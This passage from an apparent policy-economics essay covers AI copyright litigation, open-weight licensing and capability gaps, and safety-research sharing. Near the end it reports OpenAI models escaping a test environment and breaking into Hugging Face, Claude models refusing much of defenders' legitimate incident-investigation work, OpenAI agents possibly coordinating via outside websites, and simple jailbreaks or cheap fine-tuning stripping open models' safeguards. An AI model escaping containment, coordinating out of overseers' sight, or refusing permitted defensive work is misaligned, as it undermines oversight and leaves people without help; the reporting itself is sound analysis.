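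*New York Times v. OpenAI* may do so. The newspaper sued in December 2023, and the publishers in the case now assert rights in 10.8 million works. Microsoft, a co-defendant, asked for judgment on fair use in September (Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*), and the publishers opposed the companies' arguments in October (Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*). Judge Sidney Stein had not ruled as of 2 November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

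The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably isn't. This position would fit the earlier rulings quite well, since Ross lost for building a substitute and Meta won because nobody proved a lost sale. If the court accepted it, developers would have to pay for current news but not for training data. Their bill would then grow with their number of users, which is much easier for a start-up than a large payment before it has any.

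### The Anthropic settlement as a price

Anthropic's $1.5 billion piracy settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and owners have claimed 91% of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The payment per book is roughly four times the minimum under US law, which allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work when the infringement is wilful. A jury could therefore have awarded anything from about $360 million to $72 billion for those books.

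The table shows how many books three developers with example budgets could afford at that price. The last column assumes that buying and scanning a used book costs $20.

| Developer | Data budget | Books at $3,000 | Books at $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $1.5 billion | 500,000 | 75 million |
| Start-up | $20 million | about 6,700 | 1 million |
| University laboratory | $1 million | about 330 | 50,000 |

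A bill of $1.5 billion is painful but affordable for a large company. It is about 15% of the retail cost of the Nvidia chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. The same bill would bankrupt a start-up, and even a lawsuit the start-up might win can be too expensive. Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of being sued, five years before the appeals court ruled.

The $3,000 settled a piracy claim and gave Anthropic no licence for future models, so it isn't really the price of training data. Under Alsup's ruling, the lawful way to get a book was to buy a copy, which costs a small fraction of that. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but while it stands it favours a company that can organise the purchase and scanning of millions of books over a researcher who would have downloaded them. A European university is better off, because the research exception lets it mine, at no extra cost,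 any work it can lawfully read.

Voluntary licences provide another price for training data. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which a technology company would pay $5,000 to use a book for three years, and the author would receive half.

Neither price would work for the web as a whole. A typical book of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, so $3,000 a book comes to 2.3 cents a token. At that rate, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's V3 would cost about $340 billion. Sag argues that licensing can sometimes handle millions of rights, as it does for music on the radio, but not billions. He expects a licensing market only for concentrated and valuable sources such as Reddit. He seems right about licences that developers negotiate one by one.

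In the OpenAI case, 10.8 million works would come to $8.1 billion at the legal minimum of $750 per work, or $32 billion at the Anthropic price. The true figure could be much lower, since US law counts a compilation as one work and a court might count many articles as one.

### Licences, levies and what creators do

If AI developers could train on everything without paying, people might write less of the text needed to train models. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites. But those programmers had always written without pay, so royalties might not have brought them back.

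Website owners have also begun to withdraw material. Shayne Longpre and colleagues studied the sites behind C4, a widely used public training set. They found that in the year to mid-2024, owners of sites that supplied 28% of the text from C4's most important sources posted notices telling crawlers not to collect it. Such notices often also exclude non-profit archives such as Common Crawl, which university researchers depend on, while a large company can pay for access.

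Strict rights don't fully solve the problem either, according to *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026). The paper assumes that a developer can negotiate with millions of owners, which critics of strict rights usually dispute. It still finds that creators do too little creative work, because a developer with few competitors can hold down the price it pays for that work.

To see why in a simplified version, suppose each unit of quality in a writer's work is worth 10 to the developer, and producing quality *q* costs the writer *q*²/2. If the developer pays *p* per unit, the writer chooses *q* = *p*. The developer keeps (10 − *p*)*p*, which is largest when *p* is 5.

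| | Quality | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays nothing | 0 | 0 |
| One developer sets the price | 5 | 37.5 |
| Best possible outcome | 10 | 50 |

The zeros exclude what a writer earns from readers, so in reality free use wouldn't end all writing. In this example, licensing captures most of the possible gain but leaves quality at half the ideal level. The shortfall would shrink if several developers competed for the work. A copyright rule expensive enough to drive out all but two or three developers would therefore also weaken the position of the writers it was meant to protect.

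Dai and colleagues predict that the most original creators would lose most, because the developer prefers representative material and marks down unusual work more heavily. They call this an "originality penalty". They also describe a "curse of precision", in which people are drawn to write with a model's help because the model is good. Their writing then becomes more alike, and the next model is trained on poorer material even though people keep supplying new work. Both results are theoretical, and the paper doesn't measure the size of either effect.

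Their remedy is an intermediary that bargains for all creators and pays each according to how much their work adds. This restores the ideal outcome in their model, but they assume the intermediary acts honestly and knows what every work contributes. Nobody can yet reliably measure what one novel adds to a language model.

A levy avoids that bargaining. Germany has charged makers of recording equipment since 1965 to compensate for private copying, and the Indian proposal would apply a similar idea to AI. Under a levy of 1% of revenue, a developer earning $20 billion a year would pay $200 million, a start-up earning $5 million would pay $50,000, and a university that sold nothing would pay nothing. A levy therefore burdens small developers much less than a fixed price per work. Creators might be disappointed, though, because even if the $200 million went only to the 10.8 million works in the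 OpenAI case, each work would earn less than $19 a year.

### Whether the weights contain copies

A developer that trained lawfully may still infringe copyright if the finished weights count as a copy of the works used in training. Two European courts reached opposite conclusions on whether they do, a week apart in November 2025.

In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download. The High Court accepted that a model could in principle be an infringing article even though it isn't a physical object. But it ruled that Stable Diffusion wasn't one because its weights didn't store Getty's photographs. Getty later got permission to appeal.

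GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced almost word for word in reply to simple prompts. The regional court concluded that the lyrics must be in the weights, and that storing them only as probabilities made no difference. It also held that the EU exception permits copying for analysis but not keeping the work inside a model. The ruling was open to appeal.

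The courts had different evidence, so each could be right about the model it examined. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, while 15 trillion tokens of training text take up roughly 60,000 gigabytes, so the weights can hold only a small part of that text. But they may hold some works almost completely, especially those that appear many times in the data.

In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured how much of a book open-weight models had memorised by giving them 50 tokens from it and calculating the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50. A model has a 50% chance of doing so only if it gives each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance for passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book, but it had memorised little of most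 other books.

It would therefore make more sense for courts to ask whether a particular work can be recovered from a particular model than to decide whether weights in general are copies. US law is consistent with this approach, since it defines a copy as an object from which someone can perceive the work, with a machine if necessary.

The Munich approach creates much more legal risk for developers who publish their weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter out lyrics before a user sees them, and can store the weights in a country whose courts don't regard them as a copy. A developer who publishes the weights can do neither, and each download may be a new copy in the country of the person who downloads it. The developer also can't recall the file if it loses in court. Publication helps potential plaintiffs too, because Cooper's test requires probabilities that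 most closed developers hide. Developers of open-weight models therefore have more reason to remove well-known works before training, or to avoid releasing a model in Germany.

### The argument that strict rules help other countries

On 1 September 2026 the US Justice Department told Judge Stein that training on copyrighted works is fair use. Klaassen notes that this was the federal government's first direct intervention in the lawsuits over generative AI's training data. The department warned that restrictive rules would "give a competitive advantage to foreign adversaries who are not so encumbered" (Constantin, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, 2026). It also argued that only the largest companies could afford licences, which would leave them with an oligopoly. The New York Times replied that the government was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar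 AI companies" against the creators whose work they had taken (ABC News, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, 2026).

The filing doesn't bind the judge, and other officials may not agree with it. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that it surprised key agencies. In a footnote, the department dismissed the contrary opinion of the head of the US Copyright Office. Ross cited the filing to the Third Circuit (Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*) and lost a few weeks later.

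Part of the department's argument depends on whether training can move abroad. Legally it can, because a country's copyright law applies to copying that takes place there. Getty dropped its complaint about the training of Stable Diffusion during the London trial because it couldn't show that any of the training had happened in Britain. An American developer facing strict rules at home could rent computers in Japan or Singapore. The United States would lose some data centres, but the company and its researchers could stay.

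Other countries can respond by regulating sales. Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act imposes its copyright duties on any developer that sells a model in the EU, wherever the training took place. A Chinese company that wants European customers has the same obligations as an American one. But these duties don't let a European author claim damages for copying in Texas or Shanghai, and they don't affect a developer that sells only in China. If American courts followed the Munich court and treated weights as copies, moving the training to Japan would no longer help, because bringing the weights into the United States could infringe too.

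The other part of the argument is that licence fees would slow American developers. The earlier formula for a leader and a follower gives a rough estimate of how much. Suppose a leader six months ahead spends 5% of its research budget on licences, and its progress slows by the full 5%. With the same starting numbers, its lead would shrink by about two weeks in the first year and by one month in the long run. This probably overstates the effect, since a leading company can raise more money to cover the fees.

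If the law required permission, refusals would do more damage than fees, because developers couldn't buy permission at any price if owners of important material declined or couldn't be found. The department surprisingly took no position on whether a licensing system would be practical, even though the national security argument is much stronger if licensing is impossible than if it is merely expensive. The argument is also much weaker against a levy, because owners can't refuse permission under one.

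The department's point about oligopoly is more convincing. A fixed bill for data gives leading American companies some protection from American start-ups, and Ross shows that a lawsuit can badly hurt a small company. But in the racing models, fewer competitors usually mean less danger, so a policy that reduces competition could still make the winner more careful.

### Legal risk and hidden data

Fear of lawsuits is one of several reasons developers have to hide their training data. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, also list the cost of assembling datasets and the personal information in them. No study has separated these motives.

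This secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge what a model can do. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in a specialist graphics language, which looked like impressive reasoning but would be less impressive if the training data contained many similar drawings. Similarly, an evaluator who finds that a model can answer questions about pathogens cannot easily tell whether it worked out the answers or memorised them. If it worked them out, it could probably solve new problems too, whereas memorised answers might disappear if the developer removed a few documents from the training data.

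Clear permission to train would remove the legal reason for hiding data but not the commercial one. Japan's generous rule hasn't led its companies to publish their datasets. The EU combines permission with compulsory disclosure, which seems more likely to work, although a safety researcher can learn very little from a list of web domains about which dangerous documents a model was trained on. Bucknall and colleagues note that letting an auditor check whether a given item is in a dataset could reveal copyright violations, but wouldn't be enough for a thorough search for harmful content. Confidential access for evaluators would be better for that search, provided their findings couldn't be used in a copyright suit.

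### Lawsuits as a way to slow AI

Some people who want AI development to slow down hope copyright law will do it. The potential damages are enormous, and US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. If model weights counted as copies of the works they were trained on, a court might in theory order a company to delete its best model.

So far the lawsuits have had no such effect. Anthropic agreed to pay the largest known copyright settlement in US history and then released more capable models. The case took about two years from complaint to final approval, and by then the models it concerned were obsolete. A court that found infringement could also award money without ordering deletion, as US judges often do when stopping a product would harm the public.

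Copyright is also a poor way to limit the dangers of AI, because a model trained without novels or newspapers could still be dangerous. Novelists and newspapers bring most of the suits, but models learn to attack software mainly from code, much of which carries licences that permit copying. Developers also improve reasoning by having models practise on problems whose answers a program can check, which requires little human-written prose.

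Slowing only some developers may even increase the risk. If licence costs shortened the leader's advantage from six months to five, the winner's safety in the earlier race example would fall from 0.4 to 0.33. In the models, it is better to slow everyone at once, but copyright can't do that while Japan and Singapore allow training and developers can choose where to train. A court also couldn't lift a copyright ban when safety research had caught up, because the ban would depend on who owned the text.

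## Publishing weights: why firms do it and what follows

Publishing a model's weights ends their trade secret protection, which is the best protection they have. Many developers publish anyway, usually because they expect to gain more elsewhere than they lose in sales of the model.

### Why companies give models away

Suppose a developer well behind the leader earns $100 million a year by selling access to its model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can sell access too, and the developer loses $60 million of those sales. Publishing pays only if it brings in more than $60 million elsewhere. At the same rate, a leader with $10 billion in sales would lose $6 billion, so developers at the frontier have much less reason to publish than those behind it.

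Selling computing power is one way for firms that publish weights to make up the lost revenue. Xu and colleagues note that Alibaba publishes Qwen models and also charges companies to run them on its cloud. Companies that make or rent out chips gain when models are free, because a customer who will pay $10 for a finished task has only $6 left for computing if the model's owner takes $4. Nvidia offers its own compressed version of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026).

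A free model can also take business from a stronger rival. Meta earns its money from advertising, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for a company that sells access to models. He also wanted Llama to become an industry standard, so that Meta wouldn't depend on a competitor's closed system. But in April 2026 Meta introduced a new model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights.

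For a little-known company, publicity may be worth more than sales. Moonshot AI kept its first Kimi model closed, got a poor response and published the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected. American programmers then began to notice its models. Moonshot also has too few chips to serve everyone, and had to stop accepting new customers temporarily after launching Kimi K3 in July 2026. Other companies that host the model can reach customers that Moonshot can't. Publishing weights may also help a company recruit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and that sharing it gives a company cultural appeal.

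Governments have their own reasons to encourage publication. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. State policy can't be the whole explanation, since Moonshot changed course after a commercial failure. The US Congress is considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

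### What a licence holds back

Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let anyone use, change and sell a model with almost no conditions. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3, under the MIT licence, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0. Restricted licences let anyone download the weights but limit some uses. Meta's licence for Llama, for example, required companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which affected few companies besides Meta's largest rivals.

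Moonshot's licences have become more restrictive. Its 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added only one condition to the MIT terms, that very large products display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The K3 licence keeps that condition and adds another for companies that sell access to the model itself (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3*). Such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months.

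| Who uses Kimi K3 | Separate agreement with Moonshot? | Must display "Kimi K3"? |
|---|---|---|
| A bank, only for its own staff | No | No |
| A shopping app with 150 million monthly users, inside one feature | No | Yes |
| A cloud company with revenue of $5 million a year, selling access | No | No |
| A cloud company with revenue of $50 million a year, selling access | Yes | No, unless the product has over 100 million monthly users |

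The $20 million includes revenue unrelated to Kimi, and almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it. On the day the weights came out, seven companies were selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, mostly at Moonshot's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Under a permissive licence, competition between hosts tends to push prices down towards the cost of running the model. The matching prices may mean that Moonshot's terms limit this competition, although one day's prices are weak evidence.

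Moonshot's conditions protect its revenue and its name. They don't address dangerous uses, apart from a general duty to obey the law, and they don't forbid removing the model's safeguards.

The new condition makes it easier for the US government to restrict American hosting of K3, which Moonshot probably didn't want. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that US courts might treat downloading a published model as receiving information, which the government may have no power to block. Interconnected points out that a contract with a Chinese company is much easier to regulate. If the US government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, an American cloud company could no longer pay it for the right to host K3.

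### After the file is public

A developer can withdraw a closed model, and users of Anthropic's Mythos lost access to it in June 2026. SecureWorld's *Alert* points out that Z.ai cannot withdraw the copies of GLM-5.2 on other people's computers.

After publishing a model's weights, the developer also can't filter its answers or ban users. The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which is often easy to reverse, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the hacking tasks, the institute asked again a few times. The House committees estimated that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

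Users can even weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning people damaged a model's safety training while adapting it to their own needs, and standard tests often missed the change. The paper also mentions the alleged use of Llama for Chinese military purposes, despite a ban in Meta's licence.

The size of the largest models still prevents some people from running them. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so just holding them in memory takes at least 20 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Renting those chips at $2.50 each per hour would cost $50 an hour. This would deter most hobbyists, but not a criminal group that expects to steal millions.

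Publication makes AI much cheaper for both legitimate users and attackers. Björkegren cites two studies that found open models selling for 70% to 90% less than equally capable closed ones. AISI also found large savings from open models in its own tests, at the developers' advertised prices. On tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pairing, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

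### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of the gap depend on what researchers measure.

| Measure | Models or period | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking skill, AISI | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
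| Hacking skill, AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking skill, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

For its general estimate, Epoch AI combined scores from many tests into one index. For each day, it took the best open model then available and found the last date on which no model had been clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months in 2026, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't prepare for, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

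*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) warns that a single number also hides differences between skills. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

GLM-5.3 is uneven in the same way. Z.ai compared it with Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that lacks the cybersecurity safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding security flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, but 54.4% on a test of turning flaws into working attacks, compared with 78% for Mythos 5.

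### What the House committees found

Chinese developers now lead in open models. Lambert and Brand (2026) found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. They accounted for 41% of downloads over a year on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (2026). In August 2026, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that other developers had made more than 300,000 models from Qwen, but Hugging Face counted just over 150,000 in a report that month. Download and derivative counts don't show how much people use these models, because a company may download a model once and then serve millions of customers with it.

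The two House committees spent about seven months investigating Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the results on 20 November. All three companies were using Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb runs a customised version of Qwen on servers in the United States for an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The committees concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open model competes at the same price and quality.

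The committees also warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They said Americans can no longer assume that Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The committees overstate how much the gap has closed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which was probably before Mythos Preview existed. But they are right that the model is powerful. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

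Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, made the comparison with Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that, in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts and never got past those of Anthropic's own protected models.

The committees' chairmen advocate restricting Chinese models. On the day they announced their investigation, they called the companies' choices a threat to critical infrastructure (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). Their report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*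 (2026). It also recommends an American programme to build open-weight models, so the chairmen object to who publishes the weights, not to publication itself.

The committees compare the situation to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. They expect Chinese models to be harder to remove, because companies can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The comparison fails in one respect, because China can't switch off a copy of a model that Airbnb already has on American servers. The risk of dependence lies mainly in future versions, and the committees say China's government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

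The committees' most worrying example is from South Korea, where several large banks and other financial institutions suffered break-ins within days of each other in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that criminals use open models, but it doesn't show whether the attacker would have failed without one.

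### Refused defenders and marginal risk

Security is another argument for publishing weights. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's engineers first asked Claude models to help investigate, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. The engineers then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help work out what had happened. Brookings cites this as evidence that closed models' safeguards can create a security problem.

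More than 200 companies and organisations made a broader argument that month in a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that developers cannot control weights once they release them, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can inspect. They also said open models keep prices down and stop customers from becoming dependent on one supplier. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in free models, including the chip makers Nvidia and AMD and the cloud companies Amazon and Microsoft. DoorDash signed four months before the House committees criticised it. OpenAI also signed, but Anthropic did not.

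Closed developers could solve part of the defenders' problem by giving vetted organisations a less restricted model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and the defenders who used it found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But a company under attack can't wait for approval, and many small companies may never get it. Both these companies and attackers can use a published model immediately.

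Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replied that this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a criminal group can. Papadatos seems right about organisations with few technical staff, which are most of the likely victims.

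Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024 that people judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from tools already available. Suppose 20 attacks a year would succeed without AI, 30 with the models criminals already have, and 50 with a newly published one. The new model's marginal risk is 20 successful attacks a year, the difference between 50 and 30. If the model also helps defenders stop 25 of those 50, people are safer overall, because 25 attacks succeed instead of the 30 that would have succeeded without the release.

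The marginal risk of publishing a model depends on what counts as already available. A closed model counts only if criminals can get it to help them, so good safeguards on closed models increase the marginal risk of publishing an equally capable open one. Earlier open models count too. *GLM-5.3* reports that the new model, which came about two months after GLM-5.2, more than doubles its predecessor's scores on tests of how well models build attacks. CAISI had measured Kimi K3, which came out between the two, at 32% on the test where Z.ai reports 54.4% for GLM-5.3, though CAISI and Z.ai may have run the test differently. GLM-5.3 therefore appears to have added a real capability to what anyone could download.

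The marginal risk test has a weakness when developers release models often. If five releases each enable four more successful attacks, each one looks acceptable compared with the last, but together they enable 20. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do instead of by how far behind they are. That approach is better for deciding how much to spend on defence. Marginal risk is more useful for deciding about a single release, as long as someone also tracks the total.

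The delay before open models catch up gives defenders time to fix flaws. If they fixed 15% of the remaining flaws each month, 52% would be left after four months and 32% after seven. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) explains that Z.ai had held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. At that monthly rate, defenders would fix about 8% of the remaining flaws in two weeks.

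### How markets react to open releases

If open models compete away the leading developers' profits, investors should react differently to open and closed releases. Björkegren tested this with 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. He measured how the interest rate on long-term US government bonds changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. The rate typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones. The two effects roughly cancelled out when he combined them.

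Closed models tend to be more capable, and many open ones are Chinese, but neither fact seemed to explain the difference. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains from AI across more companies, which would then borrow to invest in using the models. This would fit the industry letter's claim about competition. But bond rates respond to many things, including expected growth and inflation, and the releases may have coincided with other news. Share prices would test more directly whether investors expect lower profits. Björkegren found signs that shares in American AI companies did worse around open releases, but the results were too noisy for a firm conclusion.

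A study he cites by Mert Demirer and colleagues offers better evidence of competition. They found that customers in one online marketplace moved between open and closed models as prices and capabilities changed. Open models therefore do seem to limit what closed developers can charge, at least for work that doesn't need the best model.

In the models of AI races, this competition could make the winner more or less careful, because publication shortens the winner's lead but also makes winning less valuable. Open models trail the leader's by several months, so they probably do little to help its closest rivals, whose own models are already better. They have a larger effect on developers further back and on people who want to misuse a model.

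### What intellectual property law can still control

Once weights are public, intellectual property law has almost no power over the most dangerous users, who can ignore the licence. A licence such as Kimi K3's can still bring the developer some income and give governments some influence over commercial use, but it doesn't stop anyone from running a private copy.

The law has more influence over whether a developer publishes. A developer that would lose $60 million in sales by publishing might expect to gain only $45 million from extra cloud business and publicity, and so keep its model closed. If an enforceable licence brought in another $20 million from companies that host the model, it would publish. Stronger rights in published weights could therefore spread dangerous capabilities further by making publication profitable. Stronger protection for secrets has the opposite effect, because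 it makes a closed model more valuable. If rivals can distil a closed model cheaply, its developer gains less by keeping it closed and so loses less by publishing.

A developer therefore has the most control over a dangerous model before publishing the weights, when no one else has them. Z.ai kept GLM-5.3's weights private for two weeks while it tested the model with vetted partners. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish a powerful model only after showing that they can manage its risks. They note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Intellectual property law leaves that decision to whoever owns the weights, and an owner has little financial reason to consider harm to strangers. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed models but, according to The Next Web, reportedly doesn't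 yet cover open ones.

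## Safety research: what laboratories share and what secrecy withholds

A developer that publishes its weights gives rivals something to sell. If it publishes a way to make models safer, it may also protect itself, because a catastrophe at one company would hurt the others. Suppose a new method would cut the chance that a rival causes such a catastrophe from 3% to 2%, and the catastrophe would cost the method's inventor $500 billion. Publishing the method would then reduce the inventor's expected loss by $5 billion. If it also helped the rival take $2 billion of the inventor's sales, the inventor would still gain $3 billion. A developer with only $100 billion at stake would gain $1 billion and lose $2 billion, so it would keep the method secret, even if the public had far more to lose.

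A laboratory that shares a safety method can lose sales, because many of these methods also improve the product. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems using people's judgements of the systems' behaviour, partly to help keep AI in line with human wishes. OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022, raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI then used the method to train ChatGPT.

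Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) say in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that details of safeguards are sensitive because they can help people get around the safeguards. The details can also help competitors, since a developer with better safeguards can release a model more widely. This makes Bostrom's support for sharing safety techniques harder to apply to safeguards.

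### What developers publish, share privately and hold back

Frontier developers still publish a good deal of safety research. Anthropic described in 2022 how it trained a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. That July, around forty researchers from several companies and institutes jointly urged developers to preserve their ability to monitor models' written reasoning, as TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports.

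Laboratories share more sensitive material privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview found flaws in other companies' software, Anthropic first sent the details to people who could fix the flaws and later made the details public.

Developers have more reason to withhold information about incidents that embarrass them. In September 2026 the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI why it hadn't disclosed that its agents may have used outside websites to coordinate. Researchers investigating the hijacking of a German website had suggested that OpenAI knew about it by June.

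Patents have probably had little effect on the sharing of safety research so far, because OpenAI and Anthropic apply for so few. A developer that did patent a safety method could still let everyone use it, as Volvo did with the three-point seat belt.

### Why a warning can speed up a rival

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned the public about a danger but also revealed to rivals how capable its model was. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the announcement "fear-based marketing". The economist Haotian Ding models a laboratory in this position in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026).

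A laboratory has tested a new AI system and knows three things that its rival doesn't: whether the test found proof of a dangerous capability, whether its own research has reached an advanced stage, and how much work it would take to prepare a warning, including checking the evidence and removing details that attackers could use. The laboratory can't fake a warning, but if it has proof, it can choose whether to publish one. Defenders respond to a warning by taking precautions, which makes an accident that would hurt both companies less likely. The rival then decides whether to speed up.

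A rival that hears a laboratory's warning learns that the danger is real, which makes rushing less attractive. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so the rival also has reason to think that the laboratory is ahead and that it should hurry to catch up. Ding assumes the rival still can. If the lead were too large, the warning would discourage the rival instead.

An advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose, so it stays silent more often than a less advanced one with the same proof. A rival knows this, so it infers less from a voluntary warning than from a compulsory one.

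### A worked case

In Ding's example, 70% of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced. A rival that speeds up gains 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing otherwise. Once a warning has confirmed the danger, the rival also loses 6 either way by speeding up, so it breaks even if there is a 60% chance that the laboratory is advanced. When a rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and any other laboratory loses 1. A laboratory also loses something by preparing a warning, and that loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12.

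Suppose a warning is worth 3.3 to the laboratory, counting both the lower accident risk and any reward for reporting. If the rival never reacted, advanced laboratories would send 70% of the warnings, and speeding up would pay. If it always reacted, most advanced laboratories would stay silent and send only 23% of the warnings, so speeding up wouldn't pay. The rival therefore reacts some of the time, with probability

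*x* = *b*/*b*†, where *b*† = *K*ₕ + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*ₕ − *K*ₗ)/(*q* − *u*).

Here *b* is the value of a warning, *K*ₕ and *K*ₗ are the losses to advanced and other laboratories, *q* is the 70% share and *u* is the 60% break-even point. This gives *b*† = 3 + (0.3 × 0.6 × 2)/0.1 = 6.6, so *x* is 0.5. If *b* were above 6.6, the rival would always speed up.

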